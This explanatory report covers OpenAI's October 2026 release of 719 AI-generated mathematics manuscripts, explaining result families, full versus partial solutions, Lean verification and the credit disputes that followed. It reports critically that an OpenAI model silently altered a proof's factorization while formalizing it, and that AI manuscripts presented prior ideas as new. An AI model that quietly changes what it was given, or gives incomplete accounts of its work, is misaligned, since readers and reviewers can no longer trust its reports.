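# OpenAI's 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

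## What happened, and what counts as solving a mathematics problem?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, attributes them to an "internal frontier model", which the company had not released to the public. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 result families, each of which concerns one result and may contain several manuscripts. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which left 719, as Adrien (2026) reported in *Une IA produit 719 démonstrations mathématiques inédites*. OpenAI itself presents only 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*. The headline of Qué!'s *OpenAI suelta 719 papers con problemas matemáticos ya resueltos* (2026), a Spanish news story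 from November, goes further than OpenAI by describing 719 papers with problems "already solved".

The internal model is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, such as essays, computer code or proofs. A prompt is the text a person gives the model to start from. An agent is a language model running in a loop, usually with tools such as a code interpreter, so that it can work through a long task without a person directing each step. OpenAI says that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

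### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

The formula n² + n + 41 gives 41 for n = 0, 43 for n = 1, then 47 and 53. These are all prime numbers, which are whole numbers greater than 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. The values stay prime through n = 39, which gives 1601. Someone who had worked out those forty values might well conjecture that the formula gives a prime for every whole number n. A conjecture is a precise claim that someone has reason to believe but nobody has proved.

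At n = 40 this one fails, because 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41 × 41.

That value is a **counterexample**, a single object that shows a general claim to be false. It disproves the claim completely because the claim was about every n, so no other values need checking. Counterexamples can be very hard to find, but checking one can take only seconds, as it does here.

A proof is a chain of logical steps from facts that mathematicians already accept to the claim itself, and it must cover every case. Checking forty values, or even forty billion, is not enough if infinitely many remain. Euclid's argument that the primes never run out shows how a few lines can cover infinitely many cases. Pick any whole number n of at least 2, multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to n, and add 1. Dividing the result by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole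 number above 1 has a prime divisor, so the result has one, and it must be larger than n. Therefore, for every n there is a larger prime.

An **open problem** is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has answered with a proof. A **full solution** is a proof or disproof of the problem as originally posed. A **partial result** is a proof of a special case or of a weaker statement. The forty values above are a small partial result, because the formula does give primes for n below 40 even though the general claim is false.

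Partial results can be far more impressive than that and still leave the original question open. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, like 11 and 13, or 17 and 19. In 2013 Zhang Yitang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 70 million. A year later, a group of mathematicians that included Terence Tao had lowered the bound to 246, and in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Su Weijie announced a bound of 186, which he had found with the help of AI. Interviewed by 韩 (2026) for *孪生素数间隙刷新至186*, Su did not call 186 a major breakthrough. He considered Zhang's theorem more important because nobody before Zhang could prove that any fixed bound existed. Mathematicians also can't expect to reach 2 by refining the known technique. Even assuming another unproved conjecture, it can't get below 6, and more precise calculation won't remove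 that limit.

How much a single case settles can also depend on its outcome. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The conjecture is that one exists for every size 4k. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of machine-readable problem statements hosted by Google DeepMind, lists k = 167 as the first open case. Constructing a matrix for k = 167 would be a partial result, since infinitely many cases would remain, but proving that none exists would refute the whole conjecture.

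### How mathematicians come to accept a proof

A new proof normally appears first as a preprint, a manuscript that its authors post online before any journal has reviewed it. Specialists interested in the problem read it, often find gaps, and write to the authors about them. The authors then send a revised version to a journal, whose editors ask other experts, called referees, to check it. Melissa Lee notes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that this review can take years for long technical papers.

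Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University and a former journal editor, explains in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that journal referees judge both whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. No researcher can check every result their work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust.

In the last stage, other mathematicians build on the theorem, apply its method elsewhere and teach it, which gives them more and more chances to find a hidden mistake. Sometimes this use takes the place of journal publication. The mathematician David Bessis recalls in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the preprint with his brightest idea never appeared in a journal. But colleagues have cited it dozens of times, and its definitions were included in a 700-page book.

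A problem related to the twin prime problem shows how slow the route can be. In 2013 Harald Helfgott, of France's National Center for Scientific Research, announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (for instance, 11 = 3 + 3 + 5). The first version had problems. Helfgott believed that he had fixed them, but by then the argument had grown to more than 500 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Few people have the time and expertise to check a proof that long line by line.

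Peer review also lets errors through. When the startup Axiom Math recently worked through the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is spread over decades of papers, it found 96 errors in 47 published articles. The company says all were minor and correctable. This is typical of the published literature, which is mostly sound but contains errors that an expert can usually repair.

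On the day they appeared, OpenAI's hundreds of manuscripts were at the very start of this route. According to Adrien, a proof at that point may still contain an error or rest on an assumption that is too strong, or someone may have already published the result. Computers can now do much of the search for errors, but finding out whether a result is new requires searching the literature, because checking the logic can't show that.

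### What Lean checks

**Lean** is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013. A **formalization** is a translation of a statement and its proof into Lean. The counterexample from above makes a very short one:

```
theorem value_at_40 : 40 * 40 + 40 + 41 = 41 * 41 := rfl
```

The statement is the part between the colon and the sign `:=`, and the proof is everything after that sign. Here the proof is the single word `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", an instruction to compute both sides and check that they are the same. Lean gets 1681 on both sides and accepts the theorem. If the last 41 were a 42, the right side would be 1722 and Lean would report an error.

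A research proof works the same way but is much longer. Its author, human or machine, breaks the argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify them, and the kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks each one. Mathlib, a shared library of more than a million lines, supplies standard definitions and theorems so that nobody has to start from arithmetic. While a proof is in progress, its author can write `sorry` in place of a missing part. *Formal Conjectures* therefore counts a submitted solution to one of its problems as correct only if the kernel accepts the proof and the proof contains no `sorry` or other forbidden assumption.

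Formal verification is attractive for AI-written mathematics because the kernel's result does not depend on who wrote the proof, how well it reads or whether the author has a reputation to lose. Formalizing a long argument used to take specialists months or years. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that a swarm of its agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November its researchers had cut that to 30 hours. Helfgott's theorem about three primes had been formally verified by 10 November 2026, thirteen years after he first announced it.

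### What Lean cannot check

Once the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean is correct, but it may not be the theorem people were asking about. **Statement fidelity** means that the Lean statement has the same meaning as the original problem. No kernel can test for this, because the original problem is written in a language like English or French, and its meaning depends partly on the conventions of its field.

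A small case shows how the two can come apart. The home page of the Lean project defines a prime like this:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) := 1 < n ∧ ∀ k, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ k ∣ n
```

This definition says that n is prime if it is greater than 1 and no k strictly between 1 and n divides it. Suppose an author forgets the opening condition `1 < n`. The number 1 would then count as prime, because there is no k strictly between 1 and 1. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number from 1 upwards has a prime divisor, which is false in ordinary mathematics because 1 has none. Every step of the proof would be valid, and the theorem itself would look right. The error would be in a definition some lines earlier, and in research mathematics there may be hundreds of lines of definitions to read.

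Such errors are common enough that *Formal Conjectures* sorts them by origin. The translator may have misread a clear statement, the statement may have omitted a condition that specialists take for granted, or its author may have written something other than what they meant. Contributors had fixed 291 of these errors in a collection of 7,559 statements, and others may remain unnoticed.

Errors in the original statement of a problem affect what counts as a solution, even when no computer is involved. Problem 978 in the catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős concerns a polynomial f of degree k. It asked whether f(n) is free of (k−2)th powers for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k−2 divides the value. Attempts to write this in Lean exposed missing conditions. For some polynomials, one such prime power divides every value, so the answer is trivially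 no. Proving this would have answered the question as worded, but would have been useless to anyone who cared about the intended question. Statements taken from textbooks can have the same problem. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests how faithfully AI systems translate statements into Lean. It uses 227 statements from four university textbooks and flags 18 that were false as written or had lost their context when copied out.

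AI review does not reliably catch a bad statement. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize part of the theory of machine learning, three false statements survived several rounds of checking by the AI. The agent could not prove them, so it kept leaving the placeholder `sorry` where the proofs should have been and proposing ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed explicit counterexamples. The missing proofs were at least a warning in this case, but a wrong statement that happens to be provable gives no such warning.

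The best protection is to settle the Lean statement before anyone has a proof. *Formal Conjectures* has served this purpose several times in 2026. For example, the formal proof of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, had to match a statement already in the collection. The October release came with complete Lean proofs for 42% of its results, but four days later Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

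A written proof can also be wrong even when its Lean version is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave an OpenAI model a faulty proof of this fact, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and Lean accepted the result.

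Bastounis and colleagues found related mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong. But they argue that a reader who wants to learn from the written argument, or use one of its intermediate lemmas, still needs a referee. They also argue that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in general. That claim is about all possible texts, and it does not provide an error rate for the papers mathematicians actually read.

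Lean also does not check whether a theorem is worth proving. Kontorovich remarks that it will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but interests no one. A proof can also be certified before any person has followed it. On 7 October, the day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that some of the results came with Lean certificates, but that apparently no human had yet understood "just about *any*" of the proofs. He added that the race to understand them had only just begun.

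## What did OpenAI release, and what does the number 719 count?

OpenAI put all the manuscripts in one public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store files and track changes to them. Each manuscript is a PDF with a title and a date. The one that proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in computer science, is dated 23 September 2026, and the one on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis is dated a week later. An overview document lists the result families by number and field. According to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone copy, change and republish the files if they keep the license notice and mark their changes.

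### Lean files, reasoning summaries and revisions

Many of the families come with Lean files, but reports differ widely on how many. Actu Alt Plus counts 162 manuscripts whose main result Lean has checked, which is 22% of 722. Leech and colleagues give 42%, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives about 60% in its article on the repository, *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026).

The two lower figures probably describe nearly the same set of proofs. Leech and colleagues divide by families, and 42% of 372 is about 156, which is close to 162. The 60% figure would be about 223 families. It refers to families with a formalization attached, so it may include some where the Lean code covers only part of the argument. Any such count also goes out of date quickly, because OpenAI promised to add formalizations as it obtained them. In its introduction to the repository, OpenAI warns that "some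 of the unformalized results could have issues". That warning appears in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow.

For ten results, including one in the Unique Games family, OpenAI also published the prompt and a **reasoning summary**, a condensed account of how the model reached the result. OpenAI calls these summaries "reasoning traces", a name that Leech and colleagues reject because the documents condense the model's attempts. For the other 362 results, or 97% of the release, readers have the finished paper and sometimes a Lean proof, but not the prompt or any account of failed attempts.

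OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group, an independent panel of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, on how to publish the results. The repository has protocols for revising and citing the papers, and a history file records changes. Besides the three withdrawals, OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts within days, as Adrien reported. Anyone who cites one of these papers therefore needs to specify which version they read.

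The papers' references are another weakness. OpenAI promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) complained in *oai-math-revised*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, that the write-ups "can be difficult to understand and can have incomplete citations". They set up a second repository for improved versions of the October papers, invited everyone from students to enthusiasts to contribute, and asked for volunteers to review the revisions in each field. The project will add more documents but no new results.

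### From 722 to 719

The figure of 719 is almost certainly the original 722 manuscripts minus the three that OpenAI withdrew. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) dates the withdrawals to 7 October, and Adrien counted 719 four days later. This inference assumes that OpenAI added no manuscripts in between. The withdrawals did not change the number of families, which Adrien still gives as 372.

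The confusion began when writers replaced the word "manuscripts". Adrien's headline refers to 719 "démonstrations", or proofs, although the article itself correctly calls them manuscripts. Readers of that headline, or of the later one in Qué!, could easily conclude that 719 unsolved problems had been solved. That is wrong because many manuscripts concern the same result, and many results do not fully solve the problem they address.

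### Several manuscripts for one result

Family 102 shows how one result can turn into several papers. Its first manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how close fast algorithms can get to the best answer in a wide range of optimization problems. A second manuscript proves one of these limits directly, for splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A third does the same for choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. A fourth covers another network problem. The limits in the second and third manuscripts also follow from the conjecture, so counting four solved problems would treat these consequences as separate results.

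Other manuscripts prove results that a larger proof needs. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a general method to decide whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists in 1970, but the same question for fractions stayed open long afterwards. One OpenAI manuscript gives a negative answer for fractions too. It is 62 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that its argument depends on two other manuscripts in the release.

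Families contain just under two manuscripts on average, but the ratio varies by field. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 73 papers in 40 families for theoretical computer science and 50 papers in 37 families for combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements such as networks and colorings. Another 26 families, selected from logic, quantum computing and other areas, contain 65 papers, an average of 2.5 each.

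The number 372 is much closer to a count of problems than 719 is, and both Retraction Watch and Leech and colleagues use it that way, but it is still approximate. Some families settle more than one named question. Family 179, for example, covers two conjectures, one about a special kind of Hadamard matrix and another about sequences of +1s and −1s. Families 2 and 6 together address a single problem, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns the solutions in fractions of certain cubic equations, and family 6 also proves a conjecture that Dorian Goldfeld posed in 1979. A count of named conjectures could therefore be above or below 372, depending on how it treated such cases.

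One family about fluid flow is numbered 376, but the highest family number doesn't give the total number of families because the numbering has gaps. The computer science list, for instance, jumps from 122 to 124.

### How many problems did the model solve in full?

In Leech and colleagues' breakdown, OpenAI presents 63% of the results as full solutions, and another 27% solve special cases. That is about 234 full solutions and 100 special cases, which leaves about 38 other results. Because the percentages are rounded, the first two counts could be off by one or two, and the last by a few more.

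The remaining 38 probably advance a problem without settling even a special case, for example by improving a known bound. OpenAI describes the whole set as results that "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems, in the words of Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). So by the company's own account, about 138 of the 372 results, more than a third, are partial.

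A problem of Paul Erdős illustrates the difference between a special case and a full solution. Erdős conjectured that a set of positive whole numbers must contain evenly spaced runs of every length if the sum of the numbers' reciprocals (1/5 for 5, for example) grows without limit. The primes are one such set, and 5, 11, 17, 23, 29 is a run of five primes with a gap of 6. In 2004 Ben Green and Terence Tao proved that the primes contain runs of every length, a celebrated theorem but only a special case of the conjecture. The October release has a full solution, with a Lean-checked proof for every set that meets the condition.

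For example, the OpenAI model improved the bound on how many colors you need to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. For decades mathematicians knew only that the answer was 4, 5, 6 or 7. Aubrey de Grey ruled out 4 in 2018, and the model has now ruled out 5, again with a Lean proof, leaving 6 and 7 as the possible answers.

Whether a manuscript counts as a full solution or a partial result sometimes depends on which question one takes as the original. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function, the points where its value is 0, all lie on a single vertical line at 1/2. Mathematicians who could not prove this hoped at least to show that there are no zeros to the right of some line between 1/2 and the known limit at 1. This weaker claim is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and the OpenAI model proved it with the line at 7/8. The manuscript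 fully solves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but it is a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. OpenAI reported advances related to three of the five that remained unsolved, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). None of these manuscripts solves the prize problem as posed. One of the advances is the result at 7/8. For the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the manuscripts cover "almost all" members of each family of related equations, which in this technical sense still allows infinitely many exceptions. For the Hodge conjecture, a question about which geometric shapes come from polynomial equations, the work covers one highly symmetric class of objects.

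Counterexamples account for 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, according to Leech and colleagues. 机器之心 found about 50 families with the words for "disproof" or "counterexample" in their abstracts, but it describes this as a rough search. An abstract can report a counterexample without using either word, so the higher number is the better guide. Even if all 78 counterexamples settled their problems as posed, they would make up only a third of the full solutions, so the model reached most of its full solutions some other way.

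### Where the problems came from

OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it chose the roughly 4,000 problems it gave the model, but the origins of the best-known ones are easy to trace. Some come from famous lists, such as the 23 problems Hilbert presented in 1900. Irving Kaplansky posed a group of conjectures in algebra in the mid-twentieth century, and the model refuted two of them, both about the same kind of algebraic structure. Erdős offered cash prizes for many of his questions, including $5,000 for the one about evenly spaced runs.

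Others began as one mathematician's conjecture. Paul Koebe posed one in 1908 about reshaping regions of the plane, Kurt Mahler posed one in 1939 about the volumes of convex bodies, and Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002.

These examples come mostly from 机器之心, which picked the oldest and most famous problems, so they are not typical of all 372. Much of the catalogue has titles like "Memory–sample lower bounds for noiseless Gaussian regression". Such questions more likely come from recent technical literature than from a list that mathematicians in other fields would recognize.

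OpenAI sorts the families into 17 fields. The three largest are almost equal in size:

| Field | Result families | Share of 372 | Example |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Theoretical computer science | 40 | 10.8% | The Unique Games Conjecture |
| Combinatorics | 37 | 9.9% | Hadwiger's conjecture on coloring networks, refuted |
| Algebraic and complex geometry | 36 | 9.7% | The Hodge conjecture for one class of objects |
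| Number theory | 31 | 8.3% | Whether Catalan's constant, 1 − 1/9 + 1/25 − 1/49 + …, is irrational |
| The other 13 fields together | 228 | 61.3% | Mahler's conjecture on convex bodies |

Actu Alt Plus reads this spread as a sign that the model is a generalist. The model has results in every field on the list, but the breakdown doesn't show where it is strongest. If OpenAI gave it twice as many problems in computer science as in number theory, 40 families in computer science and 31 in number theory would mean a lower success rate in computer science. The number of families in a field also doesn't measure how important or secure the results are, as Actu Alt Plus cautions.

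### The "top 500" claim

Leech and colleagues give one figure meant to measure importance. They write that the apparent proofs include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in all of mathematics. They add in parentheses that this is the view of AI systems, and link to a list on a website called Proof Atlas. If each of the 90 corresponds to one family, about a quarter of the October results concern a problem on the list.

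This is weak evidence of how much the results matter. Mathematicians have no agreed ranking of open problems, and a ranking produced by language models is not a survey of expert opinion. Because the models are trained on text, they probably rank problems higher if people write about them often. Fame and importance overlap, but a specialist may care more about an obscure question that is blocking progress in a whole field. The cut-off at 500 is also hard to defend, since nobody could say with confidence why one problem ranks 490th and another 510th.

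The figure of 90 out of 500, or 18%, is not a success rate either. To calculate one, you would have to know how many of the 500 problems OpenAI gave to the model. A problem's place on the list also reflects the standing of the whole problem, and a partial result has only some of that standing.

The ranking does support the modest claim that the release contains more than obscure exercises, but the problems themselves are better evidence for it. Hadwiger's conjecture had stood since 1943 and generalizes the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any map. Khot won the Nevanlinna Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, in 2014, after proposing the Unique Games Conjecture. In a post that TechSpot quotes, Kontorovich wrote that a human who had proved the result at 7/8 would receive "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. People who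 know the fields have made such judgments about only a small number of the 372 results.

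## What led up to the release?

In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced a much smaller batch of mathematical results and then had to withdraw the claim. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote on X that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that were "previously unsolved" and had advanced eleven others. OpenAI researchers repeated this, including Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's work on mathematics.

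The problems came from a website where Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogs Erdős's questions. Bloom pointed out that "open" on the site means only that he knows of no solution. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. The word "found" could mean locating a published solution, but "previously unsolved" was wrong. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*, or a "misinterpretation", according to The Decoder. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

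GPT-5's literature search had still been useful, because papers on an old problem may be scattered across several fields and use different terms for the same thing. Terence Tao considered literature search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. But the episode also showed a risk in counting solved problems from a list, since a problem may be listed as open only because the compiler hasn't seen the paper that solved it.

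In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems whose authors already had solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

### May 2026: the unit-distance conjecture

The first result that outside mathematicians considered important came on 20 May. It concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. Nine points spaced one unit apart give 8 such pairs in a straight line and 12 in a three-by-three grid.

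In a large square grid of n points, each point has four nearest neighbors, which makes about 2n pairs. Erdős did better by choosing a different unit. If the unit is five grid steps, a point deep inside the grid has 12 others at that distance. Four lie along the grid lines, and eight lie three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes about 6n pairs. With the best unit, the number of pairs is about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. Because C/log log n shrinks towards 0 as n grows, the count rises only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

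The model disproved this by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, there is an arrangement with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above 0. The proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that 0.014 works, as OpenAI (2026) noted. The gain is small, since n^0.014 does not reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹. But the extra term in Erdős's exponent shrinks as n grows, while 0.014 stays the same, so the new arrangements have more pairs than his once n is large enough.

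This fully solves the conjecture, but the question behind it remains open. The best upper bound, from 1984, is still around n^(4/3), and nobody knows where the true answer lies between the two exponents.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries. These give a grid in a higher-dimensional space, which the model projected onto the plane. Number theorists already knew these tools, but nobody had used them on this problem.

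Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation", according to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*. OpenAI chose and contacted Gowers and the other commentators, but they wrote their assessments without its direct involvement and expressed reservations.

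In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, several mathematicians said that a proof that Erdős was right would have been more valuable, because it would probably have needed new ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought the assembled experts could have found the counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. She also said that the model had failed to credit very similar ideas in the literature, which would be "professional malpractice" for a person who knew of them.

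Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thought that the model had been lucky to hit a problem where experts had missed a fairly simple approach. But he guessed that such problems were "actually not that rare". Within days, mathematicians had used related techniques to solve other important problems, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues, for example, disproved a well-known conjecture about sums and products for the real numbers.

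### August 2026: ten results for about $2,000

By the summer, individual AI results were appearing regularly, often on social media. The startup founder Dmitry Rybin told ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" and kept prompting it until it refuted a hypothesis about flows in networks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted 24,000 plus and minus signs that describe a set of perpendicular directions in 668 dimensions. Since 668 = 4 × 167, this appears to be a Hadamard matrix for k = 167, the case that *Formal Conjectures* lists as open.

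On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra, its next major model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each result. One result improves the limit on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Another constructs a group that is not sofic, and mathematicians had wondered for years whether such a group exists. A group is a set of operations that you can combine and undo, like the rotations of a cube, and it is sofic if finite structures can approximate it in a particular sense. Two other results together settle three Erdős problems.

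The ten results probably cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 each on average. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives roughly $2,000 as the price of the "total number of tokens" needed to find the solutions. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the token. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also treats the figure as a total, but Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, gives less than $2,000 for each result.

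OpenAI calculated the figure using the prices of an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and included only the search for solutions to these ten problems. The figure therefore excludes the cost of training Astra, preparing the manuscripts and writing the Lean proofs. It also excludes failed attempts at other major problems, which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged the team had made.

It was also unclear how much of the achievement was specific to Astra. Alpöge gave the ten problems to Anthropic's Fable model with a generic prompt and no internet access, and after a day the model had solved five of them. TheZvi argues in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that this was easier because Alpöge already knew which problems an AI could solve. OpenAI could have tested how much depended on Astra by giving its own older model the same problems and budget,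 but it published no such comparison.

Models were still improving quickly on at least one of the ten. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, proved a weaker version of the theorem on quantum games in 2016 and had always meant to return to it. A month before the announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on the stronger version, and it "didn't make very much progress". Astra's proof starts from Yuen's paper and overcomes the limits of his method. Because of the Lean proof, Yuen presumed it was correct, but he could not yet see why anyone would have thought of the approach.

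Complaints about credit followed within days. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that a key argument in the ball-packing proof came from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented it as new. The construction of the non-sofic group combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. That also contradicted OpenAI's announcement that none of the ten problems had seen progress for at least a decade. The company changed the wording and promised small updates to the paper.

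Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas correctly, and blamed the company's "big PR machine" for the exaggeration. The complaints concerned credit and novelty, which Lean does not check. The proof had used earlier work by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly published a simpler version and built on it.

### The meeting at OpenAI

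Shortly after the ten results came out, about 40 people, many of them leading mathematicians, met for a day at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. OpenAI had planned the event for months. In a talk called "The End of Mathematics", Litt described a worst case where AI produces so much research that there is little reason to keep training human experts. He considered this unlikely but wanted mathematicians to act. Bubeck suggested other futures, including one in which mathematicians work like museum curators and select from what AI discovers.

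The group asked OpenAI to do more than announce results in a blog post or a tweet, as it had done with the ten, according to *OpenAI met une nouvelle fois en colère la communauté des mathématiciens*, an article on the French technology site Developpez. This was probably a suggestion from the discussion, not a formal resolution. Jacob Tsimerman, who helped organize the meeting and was about to join OpenAI to work on AI safety, said there was "not consensus" about what mathematicians wanted (*This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Wood, who also attended, said the field had no norms yet for producing mathematics in this way.

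### September 2026: the Navier–Stokes equations

OpenAI began training the internal model on 28 August. Four days later its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, and they set the new model to work on all the open ones.

One of these asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Real fluids can't do this, so a blowup would mean that the Navier–Stokes equations stop describing them at that point. The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B state that the motion always stays smooth, while C and D state that it can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company gave the two pairs of versions to separate groups of agents.

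The first success was on a related problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found a blowup in a case with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Its researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used the company's coding agent Codex to collect each group's best ideas, and passed these on. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

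A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof of versions C and D on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize and check the proof in Lean. People directed the effort throughout, and it was much more elaborate than the work behind most of the October results, which each came from a single prompt to a single agent.

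It was also far more expensive. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*, Kahn (2026) calculates a cost of about $2 million, since OpenAI said it used at least 1,000 times the computing resources of earlier results that cost $2,000. He also mentions an estimate of $22.5 million at Astra's public prices.

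The main idea came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, both in Madrid, who had spent several years building blowups out of infinitely many layers. Each layer is a solution that behaves well on its own, with a smooth force, but together they produce a point of infinite speed. However, adding up the layers could make the combined force rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, AI supplied the last step, keeping the combined force smooth. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

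### The dispute over credit

About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement on 8 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released related results that he and Alpöge had found with several AI models. The results included a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth external force, but not a complete proof for Navier–Stokes. The two had used Codex, and Buckmaster said all their drafts had gone into it.

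Buckmaster says that OpenAI researchers told him in a call on 6 September that their model had solved Navier–Stokes, and that its approach was the one he and Alpöge had been pursuing. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions. According to Buckmaster, the researchers said that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. He also says that Bubeck offered to let him publish the Navier–Stokes result himself if he left out Alpöge, because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster recalls that when he said he would go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

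Bubeck called the allegations against him "false and inflammatory". OpenAI agrees that the rumor prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its public release. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem in a totally different way, although its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. OpenAI credited the pair with the first result on the Euler equations with an outside force. Its post at first said the company could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. The company has since said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

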